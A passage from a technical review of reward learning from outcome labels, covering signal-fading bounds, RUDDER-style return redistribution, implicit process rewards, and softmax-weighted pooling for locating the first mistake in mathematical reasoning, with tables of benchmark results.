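Emadi's example is a semiconductor process with 50 stages, a contraction rate of 0.85, a signal strength of 0.2 and 10,000 test wafers. The simpler formula gives a critical horizon of about 47 steps, and the full one gives about 48 when ε is 0.1, so the earliest stages fall outside the horizon. If the contraction rate were 0.90, the horizon would be 72 steps, long enough to cover the whole process. The number of wafers matters much less than the contraction rate, because the horizon depends on it only logarithmically.

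Suppose, for example, that there are two states, on track and off track, and the process switches between them with probability q at each step. The contraction rate is then $(1-2q)^2$, so a rate of 0.85 corresponds to switching about 4% of the time. A signal strength of 0.2 could mean that a bad step lowers the chance of being on track from 72% to 50%. After 47 more steps, this 22-point difference shrinks to about half a percentage point, which is also the typical random error in a success rate estimated from 10,000 outcomes.

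Emadi tested the critical horizon on simulated 40-step chains, with 1,000 outcomes for each of the two cases. At a contraction rate of 0.7, a classifier identified the correct case 89% of the time when the step was one position from the end. Its accuracy fell to chance when the step was about 23 positions from the end, compared with the formula's limit of 26. This confirms the mathematics, but Emadi built the chains to satisfy its assumptions and did not measure how fast signals fade in a real language model.

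The formula implies that early steps are the hardest to judge only if the signal starts out equally strong at every step. Under the strict weakest-link rule, nothing repairs an error. A step's signal still fades, because a later error may spoil the episode anyway, and the contraction rate is 1 − p. With 10% bad steps, at most $0.9^{49}$ of the signal from the first of 50 steps survives, the same factor as in the noise calculation. But a late step is no easier to judge, because an earlier error has probably spoiled the episode already, so the late step's signal is weak from the start.

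If signals fade because later steps repair errors, an early error does little harm. In the semiconductor example, an error beyond the critical horizon changes the success rate by less than about half a percentage point. Missing one such error matters little if the goal is to raise the success rate under the current policy, though many of them could add up. It matters more if the goal is to find where the reasoning first went wrong. With the hidden code, by contrast, the best policy needs every right action, even though any one of them barely changes a random policy's success rate.

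Emadi's bound also applies only to learners that compare outcomes, and a learner that uses the recorded states can sometimes do much better. Suppose a robot is in one of two visible states, A or B, switches between them 4% of the time, and succeeds if it ends in A. Being in A rather than B 100 steps before the end raises the chance of success by $0.92^{100}$, or 0.02 percentage points. A learner that compares outcomes would need more than ten million episodes to detect this difference. But 100 episodes contain about 400 switches, which is enough to estimate the switching rate, work out the effect to within about half its size, and conclude that A is better.

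This shortcut needs states that the learner can recognise when they recur. In written reasoning, the full text so far never repeats, and whether an argument is on track is what the learner has to learn. Emadi cites Kazemnejad and colleagues (2024), who found that networks trained to predict the final outcome gave nearly constant predictions for early reasoning steps. Emadi argues that such predictions can be the best possible from the available data, rather than the result of a flaw in training.

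### Why extra rollouts help little

A learner could try to strengthen a weak signal by running many rollouts from the same point and averaging the outcomes. Even if the rollouts are fully independent, doubling their number has the same effect as doubling n. At a contraction rate of 0.85, this adds only about four steps to the critical horizon.

Rollouts may also resemble one another. If the outcomes of any two have correlation ρ, then W of them are worth only

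$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1 + (W-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and this number never exceeds 1/ρ. Emadi measured the correlation for a language model on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, with up to 16 rollouts per problem. The average correlation was about 0.49, and 16 rollouts were worth only about 2.2 independent ones. The formula gives 1.9 for that correlation, so the fit is fairly close.

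A language model normally samples each solution separately, so the outcomes are independent once the problem is fixed. The correlation probably arises because some problems are easier for the model than others, so rollouts on the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. In that case, 16 rollouts on one problem estimate its success rate as well as 16 independent samples would. But they provide only about as much information as two independent samples for questions about problems in general, such as whether a certain kind of step usually leads to a wrong answer. For those questions, a developer should label solutions to more problems instead of more solutions to the same ones.

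A higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, produces more varied rollouts. But Emadi points out that it can also make signals fade faster, so neither a very high nor a very low temperature is ideal.

### Why sums are easier

The results in this section differ from those in the previous one in the aggregation rule, the coverage they require and what the learner must find.

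| Goal | Aggregation rule | Coverage | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy close to the best | Sum | Data include each step of the best policy | Polynomial in H |
| Labels of new episodes | Weakest link | New episodes come from the same policy | At most logarithmic in H, for rules such as boxes |
| A policy close to the best | Product | Data include each step, but rarely the whole episode | Up to about $2^H$ |
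| Whether one step was good, from outcomes alone | Any rule that depends on the final state | Data include the step done well and done badly | Exponential in the number of later steps, if signals fade |

Emadi attributes the contrast with the polynomial bounds to coverage, which becomes exponentially poor in long reasoning. The hidden code shows how coverage is connected to the aggregation rule. Giving a reward of 1 at the last step if every action was right turns the product into a sum, but the state must then record whether the agent has made a mistake so far.

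The best policy always reaches the last step without a mistake. A random policy reaches it without a mistake and then takes the right action with probability $2^{-H}$. Adding a record of whether a mistake has occurred to the state therefore raises the state-action coefficient from 2 to $2^H$. The bound for sums still applies, but the larger coefficient makes it exponential in $H$.

The number of labels needed also depends on the goal. The polynomial bounds apply to a policy's value, where errors in the rewards for single steps can cancel, while Emadi's bound applies to judging one particular step.

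### When real data escape the worst case

Emadi's bound holds at any success rate, but Ren and Xie's exponential bound holds only when success is extremely rare. In the hidden-code example, a single success reveals every right action, so the number of episodes needed depends on how often the policy succeeds. With 20 steps, the first success takes 87 episodes on average if the policy chooses the right action 80% of the time at each step, and about 8 if it does so 90% of the time. These numbers equal the trajectory coefficient of the best policy, which falls from a million to 8 as the data-collecting policy improves.

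The information in a pass-or-fail label follows the same pattern. A label carries one bit when half of all episodes succeed, but only about 0.00002 bits in the hidden-code example with 20 steps. The robot fleet described earlier succeeded at phone packaging 79.2% of the time before its further training, so each label carried about 0.74 bits. Developers can often get labels this informative by starting with a trained policy or easier tasks.

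Ren and Xie also prove a polynomial bound for some aggregation rules other than the sum, but it doesn't fully capture this effect. The bound grows with the reward process coefficient κ and a second coefficient, χ, which measures how much a difference in one step's reward changes the estimated value of the episode from that step onwards. Under a product, the step's reward is multiplied by the estimated chance that the rest of the episode succeeds. If this estimate is always at least v, χ is at most 1/v², but it grows without limit as v approaches zero.

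A large value of either coefficient doesn't prove that a problem is hard, because both are worst cases over all candidates, including those the data would quickly rule out. For example, under the policy that is right 90% of the time, two candidate codes that are both wrong about nearly every step almost never predict different labels, because almost no episode matches either of them. This makes κ at least $10^{19}$ for 20 steps, yet about eight episodes are enough on average to find the true code.

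Errors that recur across episodes help too, because the learner can judge a limited number of step types rather than every step separately. Suppose there are 200 equally common types, 2% of them are harmful, and each episode has 50 independent steps. About 36% of episodes succeed, and each success shows that every type in it is harmless. After about 100 episodes, the learner has very probably identified all 196 harmless types. Each harmful type has also almost certainly appeared in a failure that no other type can explain.

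If every step had a label, the learner would need about 34 episodes to see every type, a third as many as with whole-episode labels. But labelling those steps would take about 1,700 judgements instead of 100, so whole-episode labels could save a lot of work here.

The advantage disappears quickly as errors become more common. If 10% of the types are harmful, identifying the harmless ones takes about 6,500 episodes, and if 20% are harmful, about two million. Recurrence alone is not enough. If the hidden code used the same right action at every step, only two codes would be possible, but a random policy would still need about 524,000 episodes on average to produce one that distinguishes them.

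The calculation also assumes that the learner can recognise two errors as the same type. This may be simple for a robot that spills things, but a language model can make the same algebra mistake in many different sentences, so the number of labels needed depends on how well the model groups those sentences. False passes raise the number further, because the learner then has to see each type in several successful episodes before the result is reliable.

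## How are additive step rewards learned from episode scores?

Two neural networks trained on the same summed labels can predict the scores of new episodes about equally well but divide those scores among the steps very differently.

### Four networks

The simplest design is a *predict-and-sum* network, which solves the fitting problem from the first section using only each step's state and action. It is standard in reward learning, but it cannot represent a reward that depends on earlier steps.

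Early and colleagues compared it with three networks that each contain a *long short-term memory* (LSTM) network. An LSTM reads the episode in order and updates its memory, a short list of numbers called the hidden state, after every step.

- The *embedding-space* model predicts the return from the final hidden state. During training it never predicts a step reward. Afterwards, the researchers apply its output layer to the hidden state after each step t, which gives a partial return $g_t$, and take the step reward to be $g_t - g_{t-1}$, with $g_0 = 0$.
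- The *instance-space* model predicts a reward from the hidden state after each step and adds these up.
- The *skip-connection* model does the same, but its output layer also sees the current step directly. The hidden state then needs to store only what matters from earlier steps.

In the last two models, as in the predict-and-sum network, training directly adjusts the step rewards to reduce the error in the total. In the embedding-space model, the step rewards are a by-product and are not checked during training.

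### Accurate totals, inaccurate steps

Early and colleagues tested the four networks on five simulated tasks. Besides the Timer and Key tasks described earlier, they used Moving, where the treasure zone slides from side to side, and Charger, where the treasure is worth more the longer the agent has charged. The fifth task was Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover.

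For each of the first four tasks, they generated 5,000 episodes of 100 random actions, discarding surplus episodes with common outcomes. For Lunar Lander, they used 9,762 episodes of up to 500 steps, recorded while other agents were learning the task. Rare outcomes were therefore better represented than in an ordinary log of an agent's behaviour.

The table gives mean squared errors on held-out episodes, averaged over ten repeats, or over only the best five for Lunar Lander. Lunar Lander scores are divided by 100, and its step errors are in units of 10⁻⁵.

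| Model | Error in | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-and-sum | Return | 130.8 | 22.24 | 7.764 | 7.783 | 2.297 |
| Embedding-space | Return | 3.151 | 13.04 | 0.360 | 0.689 | 0.416 |
| Instance-space | Return | 7.313 | 11.13 | 0.488 | 0.628 | 1.223 |
| Skip-connection | Return | 0.605 | 5.307 | 0.391 | 0.125 | 0.501 |
| Predict-and-sum | Step reward | 0.217 | 0.068 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 7.484 |
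| Embedding-space | Step reward | 101.8 | 3.033 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 120.2 |
| Instance-space | Step reward | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 9.336 |
| Skip-connection | Step reward | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 7.365 |

On Lunar Lander, the embedding-space model predicted returns best and step rewards worst. Its typical step error was about 3.5 points on the original scale, although the true rewards only range from 0 to 2.2. On Timer, its return error was about a fortieth of the predict-and-sum network's, but its step error was 101.8, almost 500 times the network's. Every true reward in that task is −1, 0 or 1, so always predicting 0 would give a step error of at most 1.

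The differences $g_t - g_{t-1}$ always add up to the final prediction $g_T$, whatever the partial returns in between. Training adjusts only $g_T$, so nothing makes the earlier values sensible. The step errors varied widely between repeats (the standard error on Timer was 60), as one would expect if chance determined them.

Putting step rewards on the training path helps, but doesn't guarantee success. On Lunar Lander, many runs of all three LSTM models got stuck at a return error of about 2.1. In the stuck runs that Early and colleagues examined, the models predicted more negative rewards and offset them with larger positive ones. They knew that no true reward was negative, so they had already changed the output layer to discourage negative predictions, which immediately improved results. They also chose the best five repeats by step-reward error. A developer with only human episode labels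 would need outside knowledge to do either, but could still detect a stuck run from its return error.

### Training agents on the learned rewards

Early and colleagues then trained agents on the rewards from the three LSTM models. They also gave each agent the model's hidden state, so that the agent could tell, for instance, whether it already had the key. The skip-connection model produced the best agents. On Timer and Lunar Lander, they outperformed agents trained with the true rewards and true hidden state, perhaps because the learned hidden state was easier to use.

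A model's average step error poorly predicted how agents trained with it behaved. On Lunar Lander, the instance-space and skip-connection models had similar step errors relative to the variation between repeats. But agents trained with the skip-connection model earned up to about 200 points for hovering, while those trained with the instance-space model almost never earned any. A small error on the few steps that lead into the second half of a task can affect behaviour more than many errors elsewhere.

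To imitate labelling mistakes, the researchers swapped up to half of the labels between episodes in the four smaller tasks. At least 30% of labels had to be swapped before the skip-connection model did as badly as the predict-and-sum network did with perfect labels. The only exception was the step rewards on Timer.

Random swapping is a mild kind of error, however. If a fraction q of the labels is swapped, the average label of an episode with return G is

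$$(1-q)\,G + q\,\bar{G},$$

where $\bar G$ is the average return. Better episodes still get higher labels on average, so a learner with enough data recovers the right order. Labels that follow the peak-end rule could change the order.

In an appendix, Early and colleagues write that these results give them some confidence that the method will transfer to human labels, although they did not test sparse labels or comparisons. They also ask, but do not answer, what an agent should do once a model has learned a person's bias. An agent that maximises biased scores might concentrate on a good peak and a good ending instead of behaving well throughout.

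### Redistributing the return

A separate line of research started from delayed rewards. When a reward arrives only at the end of an episode, an agent learns slowly because the reward does not identify the actions that led to it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proposed moving the reward to the steps where the expected outcome changes.

Like the embedding-space model, RUDDER takes differences between successive predictions of an LSTM. But it trains the network to predict the final return G after every step, not only at the end. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) gives the loss for one episode as

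$$\big(\hat G_T - G\big)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(\hat G_t - G\big)^2,$$

where $\hat G_t$ is the prediction after step t and λ sets the weight of the intermediate predictions. This second term is what the embedding-space model lacks. The best possible $\hat G_t$ is the average return of all episodes that begin in the same way, and the step reward is $\hat G_t - \hat G_{t-1}$. RUDDER adds any difference between G and the final prediction as an extra reward at the end, so the total is always exactly G.

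RUDDER's step rewards measure how much each step changes the predicted episode score, so they can differ from the true rewards. Suppose the agent in the Key task picks up the key in half of its episodes. It always earns 20 points from the treasure in those episodes and nothing in the others. The network starts by predicting 10, and the first step receives this amount. Picking up the key raises the prediction to 20, so that step earns 10. The treasure steps earn 0 because the prediction already included their reward. The true rewards also add up to 20, but they are 1 for each of the 20 treasure steps and 0 for picking up the key, even though that step decided the outcome.

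In general, when all the reward comes at the end, RUDDER's ideal step reward has two parts:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) = \underbrace{Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)}_{\text{advantage of the action}} + \underbrace{V(s_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})}_{\text{luck in reaching } s_t}.$$

In a deterministic environment the luck term is zero, and the step reward is the advantage from the earlier sections. RUDDER therefore doesn't have to assume that the label is a sum of true step rewards. But its step rewards depend on the policy that produced the episodes, so they go out of date as the agent improves.

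Arjona-Medina and colleagues also identify an *explaining-away* problem. If a late state contains a record of everything that earned reward, the network can base its prediction on that state alone and ignore the actions responsible. They therefore give the network the changes between successive states, so that each event appears in the input when it happens. But they warn that redistribution may still introduce "disturbing spurious reward signals", because an error in one prediction becomes a reward unless the next prediction has the same error.

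A standard learning algorithm learned faster with RUDDER than without it on 32 of the 52 Atari games tested, and reached higher final scores on 29. The improvement was clearest in games with long-delayed rewards, such as Bowling.

### Fitting random subsets of steps

Least squares has a practical problem with long episodes, since every update requires a prediction for every step. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, instead pick K of the T steps at random, add up their predicted rewards, and multiply by T/K to estimate the total. They proved that this amounts to adding a penalty to the usual loss:

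$$\text{loss} = \text{squared error in the return} + T^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)\,\frac{1}{K}\Big(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)$ is the variance of the predicted rewards within the episode. With K = T the penalty disappears. With K = 1 the method becomes *uniform redistribution*, in which every step gets an equal share of its episode's label, and the learned reward for a type of step is the average of these shares.

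The penalty makes the method choose similar rewards for steps in the same episode when the labels leave the choice open. But it can also override what the labels determine. The four labelled episodes of the kitchen robot fix every step reward exactly, yet minimising this loss on them gives:

| Steps sampled | Fetch | Spill | Wipe | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.45 | −0.13 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
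| 2 of 4 | 0.64 | −0.64 | −0.13 | 0.40 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.98 | −1.40 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| All 4 (the true rewards) | 2 | −3 | 1 | 0 |

Unless the method uses all four steps, idling appears better than wiping. Adding copies of the same episodes would not change this, because the penalty applies to each episode. The order changes here because wiping occurs only alongside a spill, which lowers the label. If steps occurred independently, the penalty would shrink all differences between step rewards by the factor K/T but keep their order.

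Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and K = 64. It generally trained better agents than RUDDER or uniform redistribution, and in most tasks it also did better than a version without the penalty. The last result is a good reason to use the penalty for training agents, but not for finding mistakes, because shrinking rewards towards one another can stabilise training.

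### Other ways to divide the total

Several methods keep an episode's total fixed and change how they divide it. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's differences to segments of a language model's reasoning. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses potential shaping to reward turns in a conversation and gives the last turn the rest of the total. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) uses a graph of which earlier events explain each outcome, and passes reward back along the graph until it reaches an event with no eligible cause or hits a preset limit.

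Others work on single *tokens*. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives token t the weight

$$w_t = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q},$$

where $q_t$ is the token's relevance to the reward, $\bar q$ is the average relevance in the response, and β is between 0 and 1. The weights average to one, and every token keeps at least 1 − β of an equal share. A survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), describes a method called RED, which takes an existing reward model for whole responses and uses linear regression on its internal activations to estimate how much each token contributed to the score.

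A method can preserve the total return without dividing it correctly, for example by giving all of it to one random step. The accuracy of these methods depends on the predictions, explanations or relevance scores they use.

### Implicit process rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and these probabilities can themselves serve as a reward model. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of a model. One copy, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed, and training changes the other, $\pi_\theta$. The score of a solution y is

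$$r_\theta(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_{t} \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})},$$

where $y_t$ is token t, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and β is a constant. One version converts the score into a probability of passing, $1/(1+e^{-r_\theta(y)})$, and fits it to labels that record only whether the final answer was correct. The score of a step is then the part of the sum that comes from its own tokens.

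This design removes an ambiguity described earlier, where four complete solutions left the six step rewards undetermined. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one in both copies, so raising one token's score means lowering another's. Once every complete solution has a score, only one division into token scores is possible. Yuan and colleagues proved that the running total after token t is

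$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{\,r_\theta(y)/\beta}\,\Big|\,y_{\le t}\Big],$$

where the average is over the ways in which the reference model might finish the solution. The running total lies between the average score of those completions, which it approaches for large β, and the highest, which it approaches for small β. A step's score therefore measures how much the step improved the prospects of the solution, as in RUDDER. A wrong step that the reference model can easily recover from may lose little.

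The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for any pair of models, even untrained ones. It shows that the step scores are consistent with the model's scores for whole solutions, but those whole-solution scores may be wrong.

The scores are also unsuitable as probabilities of success. With β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used, a predicted 90% chance of passing requires $\pi_\theta$ to make a solution $e^{44}$ times as likely as the reference model does. If 45% of the reference model's solutions are correct, training can make them at most about 2.2 times as likely on average, which gives a predicted chance of only 51%. The scores can still rank solutions well, because incorrect solutions can receive much lower scores.

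Yuan and colleagues tested the ranking by generating up to 64 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems and choosing the one whose worst step had the highest score. The three models that wrote the solutions were correct 39% of the time on average with a single attempt. Choosing with the reference model's own probabilities, without further training, raised this to 45.8%. The best implicit reward model, trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, reached 50.4%, and the pass-or-fail version reached 48.4%. A model trained on step labels estimated from rollouts reached 47.8%, and those labels made it take about 39 times as much compute to develop as the pass-or-fail version.

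This test is about choosing whole solutions. On a benchmark for finding the first mistake, Jia, Fang and colleagues found implicit rewards less accurate than their own pooling method. Yuan and colleagues found that further training on step labels brought no improvement. Those labels came from rollouts too, so the result doesn't show that human step labels would be useless.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) extends the idea to agents in environments with random outcomes. Its method compares a model before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, so it needs no separate reward model. When a multi-agent system failed, the scores identified the responsible step almost as accurately as a method trained for that purpose.

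### Does a sum blame every step equally?

Jia, Fang and colleagues' objection to sums holds for a single update, which pushes the reward of every step in the episode equally. But the network uses the same parameters for all steps, so an update for one episode also changes the rewards of similar steps in other episodes.

The example from the first section, where steps A and B are worth 2 and 1, shows the effect. Its two episodes are AAB, which scores 5, and ABB, which scores 4. Suppose the predicted rewards for A and B both start at 0, and each update adds 0.1 times the episode's error to a step's predicted reward for every time the step occurs in the episode.

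| Updates | Reward of A | Reward of B | Sum of the two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 2.70 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.39 | 2.97 | 0.19 |
| 22 | 1.95 | 1.05 | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| Limit | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The rewards separate slowly. After two updates, their sum is almost right, but their difference is only a fifth of its true value. A developer who stops training when the predicted scores look good enough may therefore get step rewards that are too similar.

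The objection is correct when the network has no reason to treat the steps differently, such as when they always occur together. It is also a concern when the network can recognise each training episode, because it can then fit every label by dividing it evenly among the steps. A small hidden state makes this harder. Early and colleagues limited their network's hidden state to two numbers, but they knew in advance that two were enough.

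With implicit process rewards, training puts equal pressure on the log probability of every token in an episode, but not on the *logits*, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. The pressure on the chosen token's logit is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the token's current probability. A token with a probability of 50% therefore gets fifty times as much pressure as one with a probability of 99%. This concentrates training on places where the model had a real choice, though that choice may have been between two phrasings rather than between a right and a wrong step.

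### Choosing a method

1. Check whether the scores add up. In the model that Levien (2026), in *EM-Based Iterations for Multiple Instance Learning on a Query-Value Model*, analyses, a single selected instance determines the bag's score. If a model of this kind predicts held-out scores better than a sum does, do not use a sum.
2. If the recorded state contains everything the labeller responds to, use a predict-and-sum network. Train it several times from different random starting points and compare the step rewards. If they disagree, the labels probably don't determine them, but agreement doesn't prove that they are right.
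3. If earlier events affect how people judge later ones, use the skip-connection model. Discard runs whose return error gets stuck, and test the rest on hand-designed episodes, such as one that reaches the treasure without the key.
4. If episodes are too long to process whole, sample random steps. Repeat the fit with a larger K and check whether the order of the step rewards changes.
5. If the aim is to find turning points or to speed up training, use RUDDER. Check its predictions partway through new episodes against the final scores, and retrain it when the policy changes.
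6. If the episodes are written solutions with pass-or-fail labels, implicit process rewards are a cheap option. Test them on a small set of solutions in which people have marked the first mistake, since choosing good solutions doesn't require finding it.

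## How can pass-or-fail labels be used to locate the first mistake?

The methods in the previous section divide a score among the steps, but someone reading a failed solution to a mathematics problem usually wants to know where it first went wrong. One wrong step can spoil a solution however good the others are, so the weakest-link rule suits this purpose better than a sum.

### Prefixes as instances

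Jia, Fang and colleagues treat the whole solution as the bag and its prefixes as the instances. A solution with H steps has H prefixes, each one step longer than the last. A prefix has the label 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. Since an error remains in every longer prefix, the labels are 0 before the first mistake and 1 from that step on. If the third of four steps is the first wrong one, the labels are 0, 0, 1, 1. The largest label is the label of the whole solution, as the weakest-link rule requires.

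The model reads the solution once and gives each prefix an error probability $p_t$. A *pooling function* combines these into one probability that the solution is wrong, and training adjusts the model until this probability matches the pass-or-fail label. After training, the pooling function is no longer needed, and the first prefix that the model classifies as wrong marks the first mistake.

### Why maximum pooling collapses

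The maximum, which is the obvious pooling function, fails because the prefixes are nested. The last prefix is the complete solution, so its label always equals the solution's label. A model can therefore fit every solution's label by classifying the last prefix correctly and giving all earlier prefixes a probability of 0. For the four-step solution, the useless answer 0, 0, 0, 1 has the same maximum as the correct answer 0, 0, 1, 1. The musk molecules didn't have this problem because no shape of a molecule contained the others.

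Training tends to produce a model that detects errors only at the final prefix, which doesn't help locate the first mistake. The final prefix is probably the easiest to judge because it includes the final answer. Once it has the highest error probability in failed solutions, taking the maximum sends the entire update to it and none to the earlier prefixes.

Jia, Fang and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with maximum pooling. The average error probability across 1,024 failed solutions stayed near zero until the final step and then rose sharply. The model's accuracy at locating mistakes improved at first, then collapsed as training continued and the model became an outcome reward model.

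### Softmax-weighted-sum pooling

Their replacement is a weighted average in which prefixes with higher error probabilities get more weight:

$$\hat p = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{H} e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

The *temperature* α controls how unequal the weights are. As α approaches zero, the result approaches the maximum, and as α grows, it approaches the mean. For error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the options compare as follows:

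| Pooling function | Weights | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0, 0, 1 | 0.90 |
| Softmax-weighted sum, α = 0.2 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Softmax-weighted sum, α = 1 | 0.24, 0.24, 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Mean | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.37 |

Error probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so at a temperature of 1 the largest weight can be at most e (about 2.7) times the smallest. At a temperature of 0.2, it can be up to about 148 times the smallest.

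The temperature determines how strongly training counteracts the collapse. Suppose a ten-step solution fails and the model flags only the last prefix. At a temperature of 0.2, the pooled probability is 0.94, which is already close to correct, so training changes the model little. At a temperature of 1, the pooled probability is only 0.23, and training raises the earlier prefixes' scores.

But this pressure is the same when the mistake is in the last step and the first nine prefixes are correct. Only solutions that pass counteract it, because correct prefixes also occur in them, and any positive error probability there increases the loss.

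### The stop-gradient

Raising one prefix's error probability affects the pooled probability in two ways. It increases a term in the average, and it also shifts weight towards that prefix. The full derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \hat p}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{\alpha}\,\big(\alpha + p_i - \hat p\big).$$

This derivative is negative whenever $p_i$ is more than α below the pooled probability. In the example above, with α = 0.2, the derivative is about 1.10 for the third prefix and −0.05 for each of the first two. If the solution failed, training would raise the third probability and lower the other two, even if the first step was wrong. Training would therefore reinforce an early guess about where the mistake is.

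Jia, Fang and colleagues prevent this with a *stop-gradient*, which treats the weights as constants when computing the update. The derivative is then $w_i$, which is 0.96 for the third prefix and 0.02 for each of the others. The update now moves every prefix of a failed solution up and every prefix of a passing solution down. In a controlled comparison at a temperature of 0.2, the stop-gradient raised the average score for locating mistakes from 62.5 to 64.3.

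### When the true labels minimise the loss

Most pooling functions have no guarantee about single instances. For this one, Jia, Fang and colleagues proved that if the temperature is small enough, the true prefix labels are the only minimiser of the expected loss, ignoring prefixes that occur with probability zero. They also proved that if the expected losses of a sequence of models approach this minimum, the models' predictions converge in probability to the true labels.

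Both theorems need labels that obey the weakest-link rule and a condition called the *M-assumption*. For some constant M, every set S of correct prefixes that occurs in the data must satisfy

$$\frac{P(\text{a wrong solution that contains a prefix from } S)}{P(\text{a correct solution that contains a prefix from } S)} \le M.$$

For a single correct prefix, let s be the probability that a solution containing it is entirely correct. The condition becomes (1 − s)/s ≤ M, which means that

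$$s \ge \frac{1}{1+M}.$$

If M is 9, every correct prefix must lead to a correct solution at least 10% of the time. Checking each prefix separately is enough, because each solution that contains prefixes from S has exactly one that comes first. The solutions can therefore be grouped by that first prefix and the condition applied to each group.

This is a stronger version of the identifiability section's condition that every harmless step must occur in at least one good episode. It fails on problems that are too hard for the model that wrote the solutions. If that model can set up an equation but never solve it, the correct setup occurs only in failed solutions, so the labels can't show that the setup is harmless.

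The second condition in the identifiability section required each harmful step to occur in a bad episode with no other steps that could be at fault. The pooling function makes this condition unnecessary by flagging every prefix that never occurs in a correct solution. Flagging such a prefix carries no penalty and always raises the pooled probability of a failed solution. The M-assumption ensures that every prefix flagged this way is wrong.

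### The temperature gap

The proof requires a temperature below ½ for solutions of any length. For solutions of up to ten steps, the limit is about 0.24, and it falls to about 0.10 if M is 9. But Jia, Fang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in their main experiments.

These limits are sufficient but not necessary, so a higher temperature might still work, but it can also fail. Suppose every solution to a problem has the same correct first step, and the second step is wrong in 70% of the solutions. Suppose also that the model can set each prefix's error probability freely. At a temperature of 0.2, training with the stop-gradient drives the first step's error probability to 0, the correct value. At a temperature of 1, the probability settles at about 0.64, so the model rates the correct first step as probably wrong.

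The stop-gradient contributes to this error. It doesn't change the loss or its minimum, but the updates no longer follow the slope of the loss, so training can settle somewhere other than the minimum. With the full derivative, the first step's probability would go to 0 even at a temperature of 1, if mistakes followed it in fewer than about 78% of solutions. Jia, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems describe the minimum and don't guarantee that training reaches it.

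A high temperature may still work better in practice because it penalizes the collapse heavily. A higher temperature lowered scores on easy problems, where most prefixes are correct, and raised them on hard ones, where mistakes are common.

### How well it locates mistakes

The main test is *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of about 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first mistake, if there was one. Its four parts range from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to competition problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). A model must identify the step with the first mistake or classify the solution as correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones.

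Jia, Fang and colleagues trained models on about 445,000 solutions, labeled only by whether the final answer was correct. The table gives F1 scores for models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. PQM, a method that learns to rank the steps of a solution, needs an estimate of where the first error is.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted sum, α = 1 | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
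| PQM | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| Implicit process rewards | 45.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 32.5 |
| Labels from rollouts | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |

The pooling method had the best average, but it scored lower than PQM on both sets of competition problems and lower than implicit process rewards on one of them. With a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the pooling method averaged 37.6. Implicit process rewards had the next best average, 30.9, and did best on GSM8K.

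The F1 score does not show how rarely these models find a mistake in difficult work. On Omni-MATH, the 7B pooling model recognised 84.6% of correct solutions but located the first mistake in only 11.3% of faulty ones. Even on MATH, it located the first mistake in only a third of faulty solutions.

The method also used some step labels. The researchers tried 20 temperatures and kept the one that scored best on the MATH part of ProcessBench, where people had marked the mistakes. A developer with only pass-or-fail labels could not have done this. The comparison with PQM and implicit process rewards is still fairly even, because the researchers used the same data to choose the threshold for counting a step as wrong in those methods. The model trained on rollout labels had no such tuning.

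The advantage was smaller when the models had to choose the best of 8, 32 or 64 solutions to a problem. The chosen solutions were correct 55.2% of the time on average with the pooling method and 53.8% with rollout labels.

### Cleaner labels and other subjects

To avoid false passes, Jia, Fang and colleagues took PRM800K, a set of human step labels from Lightman and colleagues, and kept only whether each solution contained an error. They trained a newer base model, Qwen3-4B, on 30,000 of these labels with a temperature of 0.2, and it averaged 64.3 on ProcessBench. That was close to the score of a model trained on the step labels, and higher than the scores from several other pooling functions, including attention and conjunctive pooling, which learn their own weights.

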